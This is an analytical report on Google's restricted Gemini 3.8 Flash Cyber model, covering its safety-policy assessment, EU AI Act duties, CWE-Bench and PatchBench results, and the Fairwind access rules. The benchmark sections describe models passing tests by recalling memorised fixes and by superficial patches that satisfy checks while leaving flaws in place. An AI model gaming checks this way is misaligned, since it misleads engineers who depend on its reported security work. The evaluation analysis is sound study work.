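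Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Google did not repeat the full assessment for 3.8 Flash. It judged that 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the areas the policy covers, and inferred that the new model was also unlikely to reach any of the critical levels.

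Google's policy allows this shortcut because it requires a repeat assessment only if a new version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. But Google's judgement that it didn't need to repeat the assessment is in tension with the announcement, in which Doshi and Popa describe significant gains in coding and reasoning, partly from rigorous training in cybersecurity.

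In the test in 20 languages, the score rose from 58.9% for 3.7 Flash to 71.0% for 3.8 Flash Cyber. If most of the rise came from the shared core, standard 3.8 Flash also became much better at finding vulnerabilities, and Google should explain why it did not consider this a material increase. If most of it came from training that only the Cyber variant received, the card's conclusion may be sound for 3.8 Flash, but readers can learn little from it about 3.8 Flash Cyber.

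Google could answer that part of the rise may reflect fewer refusals rather than new skill. It could also answer that finding more flaws in a test is very different from enabling attacks that cause severe harm, so a 12-point gain might leave that risk almost unchanged. Both answers are plausible, but Google has not published results that would support either. The question matters more because 3.7 Flash had already reached the alert threshold.

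### How the safety policy applies to the Cyber variant

Under its policy, Google assesses a model's capabilities as they would be without safeguards. Loosening safeguards therefore cannot move a model closer to the critical level, but it does remove some of the protection Google would rely on if the model reached that level.

The policy lets Google release a model without special restrictions if it reaches none of the levels. If Google believes that 3.8 Flash Cyber is below the critical level, it has restricted the model more than the policy requires. The policy allows stricter measures based on other considerations. Google may instead have concluded that the Cyber variant is at or near the critical level, but it has not published such a conclusion.

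Google can also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. It is doubtful that 3.8 Flash Cyber would qualify, because the Fairwind Program had more than 650 partners at launch. But Google DeepMind writes that only "a set of" the partners get the restricted models, and it does not say how many. Google has not said that it used this exception.

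The policy does not require Google to settle the matter publicly. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that has not been dealt with, Google aims to share information with governments.

Google disclosed more about its next generation of models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on cybersecurity, testing by outside organisations and the Fairwind Program. A similar report on 3.8 Flash Cyber could have included where the model stood relative to the critical level and what its safeguards still block.

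### Duties under the EU AI Act

Constantin also called each new Flash model "a compliance event" under the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers every general-purpose model on the EU market. As Constantin notes, it requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. It also requires the provider to give information to companies that build the model into their own products. Only the training summary has to be public. The provider keeps the technical documentation ready in case the EU's AI Office or national authorities ask for it. Google may therefore have complied with Article 53 for 3.8 Flash Cyber without publishing anything about the model's safety.

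Restricting a model to vetted customers does not exempt it from the Act, which counts any supply for use on the EU market in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays. But it matters whether Google has offered the model in the EU. Flynn writes that the Fairwind partners are spread around the world, and Google has not named the governments among them. Constantin writes that the product line was not available in Europe at launch, but does not say which products he means. If 3.8 Flash Cyber was unavailable there, Article 53 did not yet apply to it on 2 September.

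Google may only have to keep its existing documents up to date for Gemini 3.8 Flash, rather than write new ones. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats further training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, and 3.8 Flash builds on 3.7 Flash, which builds on 3.6 Flash.

Article 52 concerns models with systemic risk, those capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks. That period starts when the model passes the threshold, or when the company knows that it will, which is normally before release. It therefore means little that, as Constantin points out, the deadline is shorter than the three weeks between 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

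Small models are less likely to pass the threshold, as Constantin notes, but the Act counts all the computing used to train a model. If Google made each Flash model by training the previous one further, the total grew with every version. Google has not disclosed that total for any Flash model, or said whether it has notified the Commission about them.

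## The 47.2% score on CWE-Bench

Google's own engineers compared the Chrome patches. Doshi and Popa also cite an outside measure of patching, CWE-Bench, which tests coding agents on repairing 100 vulnerabilities. Collinear AI (2026), a company in Sunnyvale, California, published the test on 2 September, the day Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

### What an agent has to do

Collinear organised the test around the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The flaw in the online shop, which lets customers open each other's invoices, is an example of one type. The 100 tasks cover 54 of the catalogue's more than 900 types. They also cover all ten categories in the 2025 OWASP Top 10, a non-profit security foundation's list of the most serious risks to web applications. CWE-Bench is therefore much broader than CyberGym,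 which covers only memory errors. But it averages fewer than two tasks per type, so it can show little about how well a model handles any one type.

Nazneen Rajani, Collinear's chief executive, says the test applies "known vulnerabilities to known open-source code bases". In at least some tasks, Collinear also adds a new version of the flaw that no public record describes.

Collinear AI gives an example involving login tokens. A token is a string of characters that a website gives a visitor's browser after login, so that the visitor doesn't have to enter a password on every page. If a customer's laptop is stolen, the website has to revoke the laptop's token, or the thief stays logged in. A program may need to revoke tokens on several paths, such as logging out, changing a password and closing an account. In Collinear's task, public sources documented some of the faulty paths, and Collinear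 had introduced another. Three of four leading agents fixed the documented paths but missed the new one, and Collinear gave them no credit.

Grading a task as all or nothing makes sense for security, because an attacker needs only one open path. But a patch that closes most of the paths then gets the same score as one that closes none. A company whose engineers review every patch could still use a partial fix, if they notice it is partial.

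Models also write partial fixes outside CWE-Bench. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a password manager company, tested one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on six serious, complex vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions and the way the models worked, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known path without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the paths, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Collinear's example describes the same mistakes, but six difficult vulnerabilities are too few to show how often models make them in general.

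Collinear's launch release does not describe the grading in detail or specify how much information about the flaw an agent gets at the start. Both affect how hard the test is. Repairing a known flaw in a known file is much easier than searching a whole program for one.

### Tests with similar names

Several other tests have names that are easy to confuse with CWE-Bench. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue of published vulnerabilities in which each entry describes one flaw in one product. A CWE entry describes a type of flaw.

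At least two tests are called CVE-Bench, and they measure opposite skills. *CVE-Bench* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) tested whether agents could repair real vulnerabilities from the catalogue, so a high score would reassure a defender. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes a test of whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, and a high score there might be a reason to restrict a model. CWE-Bench-Java is a research collection of known vulnerabilities in Java programs, for testing tools that find flaws. Scores on these tests are not comparable with the 47.2%.

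### The launch results

Doshi and Popa report a pass@1 of 47.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and 47.8% for an unnamed "leading frontier model". Claude Fable 5, a large Anthropic model, is first on Collinear AI's leaderboard, so it is almost certainly the model they mean. But Collinear lists Fable 5's score as 47%, and 47.8% would normally round to 48%.

The simplest explanation is that Collinear dropped the decimals. If it had rounded in the usual way, Fable 5's score would have to be below 47.5% and might be lower than that of Google's model.

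A difference in settings is a less likely explanation. Developers can set how much a model reasons before it acts, and Collinear's 47% is for Fable 5 at maximum reasoning. If Google quoted a run at a lower setting, that run's 47.8% should have put it at the top of Collinear's leaderboard instead. The two companies may also have used results from different days. Neither has explained the difference.

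Both scores include decimals, so Collinear must have run each task several times. A single attempt at each of the 100 tasks would have produced whole-number percentages. Five attempts per task would fit both scores exactly, with 236 successes out of 500 for Google's model and 239 for Fable 5, a lead of three attempts. Other numbers of attempts could produce the same rounded scores.

There were 18 tasks that no model solved. At least one model solved each of the other 82 at least once, although the best model succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts. A company could in principle run several models and keep whichever patch was correct, but it would have to recognise the correct patch, which is harder than spotting a crash in CyberGym. If an agent missed one of the token paths, there would be no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

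Some of the 18 tasks may be very difficult, and others may have faulty grading, as some well-known tests have had. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing ordinary software problems, in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) blames both leaked answers and flawed grading. Some checks were so narrow that they could reject correct solutions, and others required things the task had not mentioned. Rajani calls Collinear's tasks "hard but fair", but a task that no model solves deserves a careful check by a person.

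### What the Pareto frontier means

Doshi and Popa write that the model is on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that a customer cannot get a better score without paying more, or pay less without accepting a lower score. The figures in this example are invented.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | $10 | Yes |
| B | 47% | $4 | Yes |
| C | 40% | $5 | No, because B is better and cheaper |
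| D | 10% | $1 | Yes |

Model D is on the frontier because it is the cheapest model, even though it fails nine tasks out of ten. Being on the frontier therefore does not show that a model is good value for a particular customer. That depends on how much the models differ in cost.

Google says its model costs "significantly" less than the leader but gives no figures. Collinear AI plotted scores against average cost per run, but its release doesn't give the costs as numbers either. Collinear places three models on the plot's frontier, each set to a high level of reasoning: GPT-5.6 Sol, Flash Cyber and Fable 5.

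Flash Cyber scored slightly lower than Fable 5, so it must have cost less to be on the frontier. By the same logic, GPT-5.6 Sol must have cost less than Flash Cyber if it scored below 47.2%, as seems likely. In that case, Flash Cyber was in the middle on both score and cost, with a score close to Fable 5's.

Like Wiz, Collinear may have calculated costs from the introductory price of standard 3.8 Flash. At double that price, Flash Cyber's cost advantage would halve, but it would probably stay on the frontier as long as it cost less than Fable 5, the only model known to have beaten it at launch.

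### How precise the score is

A model that scores 47.2% on one set of 100 tasks would probably score a little higher or lower on another set of the same kind. The standard error, calculated as for CyberGym with one attempt at each task, measures the typical size of that variation:

√(0.472 × 0.528 / 100) ≈ 0.050

The standard error of the 47.2% score is 5 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors on either side of a score covers the true rate roughly 95% of the time, so the model's true rate could plausibly be between 37% and 57%.

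Running each task several times makes the score more precise by averaging out a model's luck on each task, but it doesn't remove the effect of which tasks Collinear happened to choose. If Flash Cyber always solved the same 47 tasks and always failed the other 53, the standard error would still be 5 points however many attempts it made. If it had the same chance of solving every task, five attempts at each would reduce the error to 2.2 points.

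The model left 18 tasks unsolved, so its chance of success was not the same on every task. If it could never solve those 18 and had an equal chance on each of the other 82, the standard error with five attempts would be about 3 points. The actual standard error is probably between 3 and 5 points, which gives a range of 41% to 53% at its narrowest.

This calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample and that success on one is unrelated to success on another, but neither assumption is quite true. Collinear chose tasks to cover many types of weakness and may have preferred hard ones. If several tasks use the same program, a model that misunderstands the program may fail all of them, which would make the real error larger than 5 points. The range also applies only to tasks like Collinear's, and a company's own code may be much easier or harder to patch.

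The 0.6-point gap between the two models is too small to rank them. If each score has an error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the difference has an error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, which is around twelve times the gap.

Both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would be more precise. Only tasks that one model solved and the other failed would affect the comparison. With one attempt at each task, there would have to be at least six of these, even if one model won all of them, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the models were equally good, one of them would win six out of six about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶) and five out of five about 6% of the time.

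Per-task results would also help customers compare models. Collinear AI reports that performance varies between types of weakness. An online shop cares more about access checks than memory errors, and two models with the same overall score might differ greatly on access checks. Per-task results would also show whether the models fail on the same tasks, and therefore whether it is worth paying for both.

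### Memorised fixes

The open-source programs in CWE-Bench were probably in models' training data, along with published fixes for many of their flaws, so a model might reproduce a fix from memory instead of working it out. Rajani accepts that all the leading models have learned about these vulnerabilities and programs, and argues that this makes the low scores more striking. Collinear calls the test "held-out", meaning it keeps the tasks out of models' training data. Collinear also changed the flaws, as in the token example, so that recalling a published fix would not be enough.

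These precautions are sensible because memorisation has distorted other security tests. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) checked results from a leaderboard for coding agents run by his employer, the security company Endor Labs. He confirmed 182 cases in which an agent had broken the rules by recovering an existing fix. In 137 of them, the model had recalled the fix from training. The evidence included comments hundreds of characters long that some models reproduced word for word, and vulnerability catalogue numbers that others wrote even though they appeared nowhere in the task.

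Memorisation helped some models much more than others. Compagna compared Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same harness, Cursor. Claude initially produced secure code in 24.7% of tasks and Gemini in 16.9%. After he removed recovered fixes and corrected some scoring errors, Claude scored 20.7% and Gemini 17.9%, reducing Claude's lead from 7.8 points to 2.8.

Newer models still recall published fixes. In November, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reported that the company had removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions for this reason. Fable 5.2 is a later version of the model that led CWE-Bench at launch. If even a few recalled fixes got past Collinear's precautions, they could easily account for a lead of 0.6 points.

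A model that has memorized published patches would be useful to a company running old software with a known flaw. But Google promotes Flash Cyber partly for newly discovered vulnerabilities, which have no published patch to memorize.

### PatchBench and the effect of weak checks

A patching score also depends on how thoroughly the testers check each patch. Shen, Li and colleagues at the University of Maryland measured this effect in *PatchBench*, published in September 2026, the same month as CWE-Bench. They did not test Flash Cyber, but they did test Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model behind Google's July security model.

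Shen and colleagues began with SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 patching tasks. It accepts any patch that stops one known exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in OpenAI's harness, Codex. They suspected that many of those patches were memorised or superficial.

To look for memorised patches, they gave each patch a score for its similarity to the one the project's developers had written:

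similarity = 0.3 × W + 0.3 × K + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × D

W is the overlap in wording between the two sets of changes, and K is the same overlap with extra weight on the programming language's keywords. S compares the structure of the surrounding code, and D compares how data moves through it. Each runs from 0 to 1. They counted a patch as probably memorised if it scored above 0.75.

On average, 25% of the agents' patches passed that threshold. When the same models worked without a harness and saw only the vulnerable code, 11% of their patches did. Shen and colleagues suggest that a harness helps a model remember a fix by showing it more of the original program. An agent with more information may also be more likely to work out the same fix as the developers, especially if the fix is short. The copied comments that Compagna found are stronger evidence of memorisation than similar code.

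Superficial patches were also common. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the flaw outside the functions listed in the crash report. Codex still changed one of the listed functions in 64% of those cases, and its patches passed. In the online shop, an equivalent patch would refuse the exact request in the engineer's test but leave every other invoice exposed.

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 projects written in C and C++. In every task, the cause of the flaw is away from where the program crashes. To prevent memorisation, Shen and colleagues moved each old flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the code around it, so the original patch no longer worked. The share of patches that looked memorised fell to almost zero.

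They also checked each patch more strictly. The patched program had to withstand many variants of the original exploit, pass the project's own tests, and produce the same output as a correctly patched copy on harmless inputs. In the shop, the last two checks would catch a patch that blocked every invoice.

| Agent | Stopped the original exploit | Stopped all variants | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
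| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Checking only the original exploit would have made the success rate 1.83 times as high on average (83.1 ÷ 45.3) and ranked some agents wrongly. GPT-5 stopped the original exploit far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

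CWE-Bench is probably stricter than that, since Collinear failed the agents that missed one token path. It is less clear how well the benchmark catches patches that break the program. In PatchBench, a test that checked every variant of the exploit but ignored normal behaviour would still have overstated the success rate by a factor of about 1.45 (65.9 ÷ 45.3). If Collinear's checks have a similar gap, Flash Cyber's rate of fully correct patches could be well below 47.2%.

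Even strict checks miss some bad patches. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches by hand and found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed every check left part of the vulnerability's cause in place.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether more computing would help. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 59.2% to 61.5%, and that of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%. This is a problem for Google's argument for making many calls to a cheap model, an approach that works best for finding flaws. In patching, a higher limit is little help once the agent treats the patch as finished. Several independent attempts might help more than one longer run, but the researchers did not test that.

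### Collinear's business and the case for an audit

Collinear AI makes tests, training data and reinforcement-learning environments for companies that develop leading models. In these environments, a model practises a task and an automatic check rewards it when it succeeds. A CWE-Bench task has much the same parts: a flawed program, an agent that tries to repair it and a check on the result.

Collinear therefore has a commercial reason to publish a test on which every model does badly. Rajani says the company built CWE-Bench to help developers improve faster and to show them what to work on next, and Collinear sells products for that purpose. The scores may still be accurate, since a test that was unfair to the leading models would annoy the customers Collinear wants. But Collinear's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence that the tasks are realistic and the grading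 is sound.

Google and Collinear must also have worked together before the launch, because Flash Cyber was not publicly available and Google published its score on the day the test came out. Neither company has said whether Google buys training material from Collinear. Such material could prepare a developer's models for the style of the tasks, even if it included none of the tasks themselves. Google's model came second at launch, so there is no sign that Collinear favoured it.

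Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, and that testers should publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the grading, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. This is harder for a held-out test, because publishing the tasks would let developers train on them. Collinear could have independent reviewers examine the tasks in private, or publish a few tasks and then retire them. It could also publish per-task results without revealing the tasks.

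### Scores since September

Newer models soon scored much higher. The later figures below come from comparison tables Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 4 models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, released in October.

| Model | CWE-Bench at launch | CWE-Bench, later table | CWE-Bench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 47.2% | not given | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.8% | not given | not given |
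| Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | 58.0% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not given | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 68.0% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 68.0% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | not given | 71.0% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | not given | not given | 66.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | not given | not given | 70.7% |

The three columns may not describe the same test. Collinear labelled its launch chart "v0". Google DeepMind's table with Gemini 4 Carbon gives no version number, so it may use either the launch version or a revised one. *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) announced the new version on 3 November, with contributors from Collinear and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Its full title includes the phrase "more coverage, quality, and transparency". More coverage would mean different tasks, and better quality could mean different grading,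 either of which could raise or lower a model's score even if the model stayed the same.

Only Claude Opus 5.5 has a score in both of the later columns. Its scores of 67.0% and 67.1% suggest that the two versions are about equally hard overall, but this is only one model, and an error of several points on each score could easily hide a real difference in difficulty. Gemini 4 Neon's 70.7% on v2 therefore does not show that it is worse at patching than Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 71.0% on the earlier version.

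The testers also seem to have run or reported CWE-Bench differently in the table with Carbon than in September. All five scores in that table are whole numbers, which would be very unlikely with five attempts per task, since only about one score in five would be a whole number. Either the testers ran each task once or someone rounded the results. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the standard error for Carbon's score is about 4.5 points, so its lead of 3 points over Argon and GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error.

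The difference between Flash Cyber and Carbon is much larger, at 23.8 points. Its standard error is about 6.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Most of the gap probably comes from better models, since models from three companies scored about 20 points or more above the September leader. Revised tasks, a different harness or training on similar tasks could account for some of it.

If the tasks stayed about as hard, Flash Cyber's patching score was near the top for only a few weeks. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available on 13 October, scored 20.8 points higher than Flash Cyber, a specialised model that Google had restricted the month before.

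## Who may use the model, and on what terms

Governments are only one of the groups that can get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Constantin's headline in The Next Web called the model "limited to governments", although the article itself has it going to "trusted testers and governments". Google's own list is broader than either. On the day of the release, Flynn named three groups that would get access first:

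- governments and national cyber authorities, to protect public-sector networks and services for citizens
- operators of critical infrastructure, including healthcare, telecommunications, energy and financial networks
- core technology platforms, whose software so many others rely on that securing it protects millions of users at once

Many infrastructure operators and most large technology platforms are private companies, so the headline leaves out a large share of the intended users. Flynn's post also shows the logos of some partner companies.

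The phrase "trusted testers" is also misleading. It suggests people trying out an unfinished product, but Google is offering the model for protecting systems already in use. Neither Flynn nor Doshi and Popa used the phrase when they announced the model. Other outlets described the groups correctly. Markovic listed government authorities, infrastructure operators and software maintainers, and SiliconANGLE wrote that the programme was open to technology firms, government agencies and infrastructure operators.

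### How Google's wording changed

Google never said either of its Flash Cyber models was only for governments. In July, Popa and Flynn promised the earlier one to "governments and trusted partners", which could have meant almost anyone Google chose. Flynn used the same phrase in September to introduce the Fairwind Program, but this time he also listed the groups it covered.

In July, Google planned to give partners the model only through the CodeMender harness. Google DeepMind now writes that partners get the model and "can" use it in CodeMender, which suggests that they may also run it in their own harness. A large security company might well prefer that, but a hospital probably would not, because it would have to build the checks that CodeMender already performs.

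The scope of "core technology platforms" is less clear. Flynn's term sounds more like large companies, while Doshi and Popa write of "software maintainers", which could include volunteers who look after small but widely used open-source programs. The rules also favour companies, since they are written for organisations with a security team and a Google Cloud account. A volunteer who maintains a program alone would struggle to meet them, however widely the program is used.

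Flynn presents the three groups as a first stage and promises to expand access. Google soon extended the programme to its new general model, Gemini 4 Argon. Kovacs (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, that Google was rolling out the model first to selected defenders in the Fairwind Program. General release followed on 13 October, giving them a head start of about two weeks. Google has announced no general release for 3.8 Flash Cyber. The headline's phrase "guardrail-free" does not apply to 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Doshi and Popa describe as having more permissive safeguards.

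### How an organisation applies

An organisation applies by contacting its Google Cloud account team. Google DeepMind directs applicants who are not yet customers to the instructions for setting up a cloud account, so in practice an organisation has to become a Google customer before it can ask for the model.

Google then verifies the applicant organisation's security history. Google said it would also look for "a proven track record of ethical operations and research", according to Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Cyber Variant*. A long-established bank or telephone company can show such a record more easily than a security company founded last year, which has little to show however honest it is.

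Google promises to respond "as soon as we can" to applicants who meet its criteria. It gives no deadline, and the promise does not clearly cover applicants who do not meet them.

A successful applicant can start work after accepting the programme's terms. To set up CodeMender, the applicant's staff create a Google Cloud project, install a command-line program, copy the code they want to examine into a working folder and configure the sandbox. They can then use CodeMender to find, verify or fix flaws, and can choose the model for each command, according to Google Cloud's documentation.

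### The rules partners must follow

Partners who receive access agree to ongoing rules. The table lists the rules Google DeepMind has published and the risk each one most plausibly addresses.

| Rule | Risk it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only internal cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing staff may use the model | Employees with no security duties use it for attacks, or lose control of their access | A member of the security team misuses it |
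| Each user logs in individually | Nobody can tell who made a harmful request | Someone borrows a colleague's unlocked computer |
| Logins need phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | An outsider steals a password and uses the model | An attacker takes over a computer that is already logged in |
| The organisation tracks its employees' access and use | Misuse by an employee goes unnoticed | The organisation itself intends the misuse |
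| No sharing, redistribution or sale of access | An organisation that Google has not vetted gets in through one that it has | A partner passes on what the model found |
| Dual-use work only for defensive or academic research purposes | A vetted organisation uses the model to attack others | The same request can serve either purpose |

The programme page requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, while Flynn's announcement mentions only multi-factor authentication in general. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent by text message. But a criminal with a fake login page can trick an employee into entering both the password and the code. Phishing-resistant methods prevent this. A physical security key, for example, responds only to the genuine website.

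Individual logins and tracking depend on each other. If eight analysts share one account, the organisation cannot tell from its records which of them asked for an exploit.

Only permitted internal security teams may use the model. Software developers outside those teams cannot run it, even though they normally write and approve patches, so the security team has to run it and pass the patches on. An organisation that pays an outside company to handle its security might be unable to use the model at all, because the company's staff are not internal and partners cannot share access. Google could accept the outside company as a partner, since Flynn counts "cybersecurity partners" among the programme's members. But Google does not explain in its published summary of the rules whether such a company may use the model on its clients' systems.

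Google permits dual-use work for academic research, although universities are not among the first three groups. Some universities may qualify as partners, or the rule may be meant for researchers at companies and public agencies.

Most of these rules protect against careless partners, dishonest employees and thieves. They do much less to stop a partner that wants to misuse the model, because that partner controls the logins and keeps the records. Google relies mainly on a background check, made before it grants access, to screen out such partners.

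### Example: a hospital group

Suppose a group of ten hospitals wants the model. Healthcare is one of the sectors Flynn names, so the group is eligible in principle. The group employs six people in cybersecurity and 20 software developers. The developers wrote its appointment website and the programs that pass test results between departments.

The head of security contacts the group's Google Cloud account team. Google checks the group's history and finds that criminals broke into its network three years ago. Google has not explained how it weighs a past break-in, which could count against the group as a sign of poor security or in its favour as a sign that it needs help. Refusing every group that has had a break-in would exclude many of the organisations that need the model most.

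If Google accepts the group, the six security staff get individual accounts and security keys. They use CodeMender to examine the appointment website and send the resulting patches to the developers, who have no access themselves.

However, much of a hospital's software comes from outside suppliers, and CodeMender works on source code, which suppliers often don't share. If the patient-record system has a flaw, the hospital group usually has to wait for the supplier to patch it. According to Kovacs, Google said Gemini 4 Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals around the world. Google has good reason to include technology companies, because giving Flash Cyber to the maker of such software would protect far more patients than giving it to hospitals one at a time.

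Smaller hospitals may not have a security team. In iMagazine's *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026), the Polish columnist Dariusz Hałas imagines Mr Zbyszek, who resets passwords and repairs the cardiology printer at a hospital, patching unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, an idea he calls a farce. Google's rules would probably exclude Mr Zbyszek because he doesn't belong to a security team. That would leave his hospital without access, although its patients face the same risks as patients elsewhere.

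Google offers such hospitals some help outside the Fairwind Program, at least in the United States. Its charitable arm, Google.org, has given $36 million to 35 "cyber clinics", according to Flynn. The clinics provide free, hands-on support to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and town utilities. Flynn describes the clinics as a separate project, although Hałas treats them as partners that will help hospitals run the restricted model.

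### What the hospital group could use if refused

A group that Google refuses can still use the CodeMender harness with publicly available models, as any Google Cloud customer can. CodeMender supports the main programming languages, including Java, Python and JavaScript. According to Google Cloud, security teams can also import a list of suspected flaws from another scanning tool for CodeMender to verify and fix.

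The group would lose some ability to find flaws. In Google's 20-language test, the restricted model scored about 12 points higher than 3.7 Flash, CodeMender's default at the time of the launch. The gap may have narrowed since standard 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash in October.

Refusals could be the more serious loss. A public model may help patch the appointment website but refuse to analyse malicious software the team found on a hospital computer. The team would then have to analyse it by hand, possibly during an attack.

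The group would need to check CodeMender's conditions before relying on it. According to TechRepublic, customers in July could use the preview only for testing and evaluation, not for commercial or production work. Flynn's September invitation to all cloud customers does not mention that limit, so Google may have lifted it. Constellation Research reports that customers will pay by the token after the preview.

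The group could also apply to Anthropic's vetting scheme. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce a preview of the scheme, which lets approved organisations use several Claude models for security work on Google's cloud. The group may therefore have an alternative to ordinary public models even if Google refuses its application.

### What "more than 650 partners" means

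Flynn writes that the Fairwind Program has "more than 650 participating partners globally". Google DeepMind writes that "a set of" the partners get exclusive access to the cyber models, which suggests that not all partners have 3.8 Flash Cyber.

The figure of 650 is best taken as the size of the programme, not the number of organisations using the model, because the programme page refers specifically to a set of the partners. However, Google may use "a set of" loosely. Doshi and Popa write that the model is available to "a set of trusted defenders via the Fairwind Program", which could describe all the partners, so every partner might have the model.

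Google has not explained what the remaining partners receive. They may use CodeMender with public models, get early access to other Google models or still be waiting for approval. Google announced the programme and the number of partners on the same day, so those partners must have joined before the public launch. New applicants therefore cannot use the number to estimate their chance of being accepted.

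The risk of misuse depends partly on how many organisations have access. Suppose each one independently has a 0.1% chance of losing control of its access in a given year. The formula given earlier for repeated calls to a model then gives a chance of about 5% that at least one of 50 organisations will do so, and about 48% for 650. The 0.1% is invented, and a single incident might do little harm. But a programme that is quite safe with 50 members may need stricter rules with 650, so it would help to know how many partners actually have the model.

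### What Google has not made public

Google did not name the governments with access when it launched the model, as Constantin noted. Google Cloud will give Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early access to a later model, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, and to CodeMender, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. This mix of public agencies and private companies is much like the one Flynn described, but it does not show that Japan had access to 3.8 Flash Cyber.

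Which governments get access matters because many states carry out cyberattacks as well as defend against them. Google's rule would admit a government's internal security team and exclude a unit that breaks into foreign networks, but in some countries the same agency does both jobs. Google has not explained how it judges a state's "record of ethical operations", or whether it would treat an allied government's spying differently from a hostile one's.

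Google has also not published its full criteria for other applicants or how many applicants it has refused. Without this information, nobody outside Google can tell whether it vetted its more than 650 partners strictly or accepted almost everyone who applied.

Google has said little about how it would detect a breach of the rules. Partners have to track their own employees, but it is unclear whether they must send those records to Google. Google Cloud says no Google engineer can read customers' data in CodeMender. If that promise applies unchanged to Fairwind partners, Google's staff could not open a partner's session to check whether its purpose was defensive. Google does receive usage figures, such as the number of tokens and the length of each command, so it could notice a sudden jump in activity. It could also check requests automatically.

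A partner that cares about secrecy will welcome those promises, because a list of unpatched flaws in a power company's systems would be valuable to an attacker. Closer monitoring would make misuse easier to detect, but it would also give more people at Google access to such lists.

The penalties are also unclear. Google's general cloud terms let it suspend a customer that breaks the agreement. It can also suspend one whose use it reasonably believes poses a risk to Google or anyone else, according to a record of the terms kept by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' contracts. Fairwind partners are cloud customers, so these terms probably apply to them unless their own contracts differ. If they do apply, Google could suspend a partner on reasonable suspicion, without proving misuse. The partner would lose access to the model but would still have any exploits it had already produced.

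Flynn promises "a fraction of the operating cost" of traditional frontier models, but without a published price, a hospital group cannot budget for the model.

### The objection that states come to depend on Google

Hałas argues that the programme makes states dependent on a single company. In his view, Google has appointed itself a global judge of morality that decides who may have a powerful tool, and only Google understands the tool well enough to run it. He predicts that governments will accept the arrangement because automated attacks leave them little choice, and that control of public infrastructure will pass to a technology company.

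He compares the programme to Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments it had approved, supposedly for use against terrorists and drug cartels. Governments then used it against journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians, including in Poland. The comparison is a fair warning about vetting, since an approved government can change its behaviour or its leaders. But Pegasus was designed for spying, while Google says it prioritised patching over exploitation. Google also runs the CodeMender agent on its own servers and can withdraw access to it.

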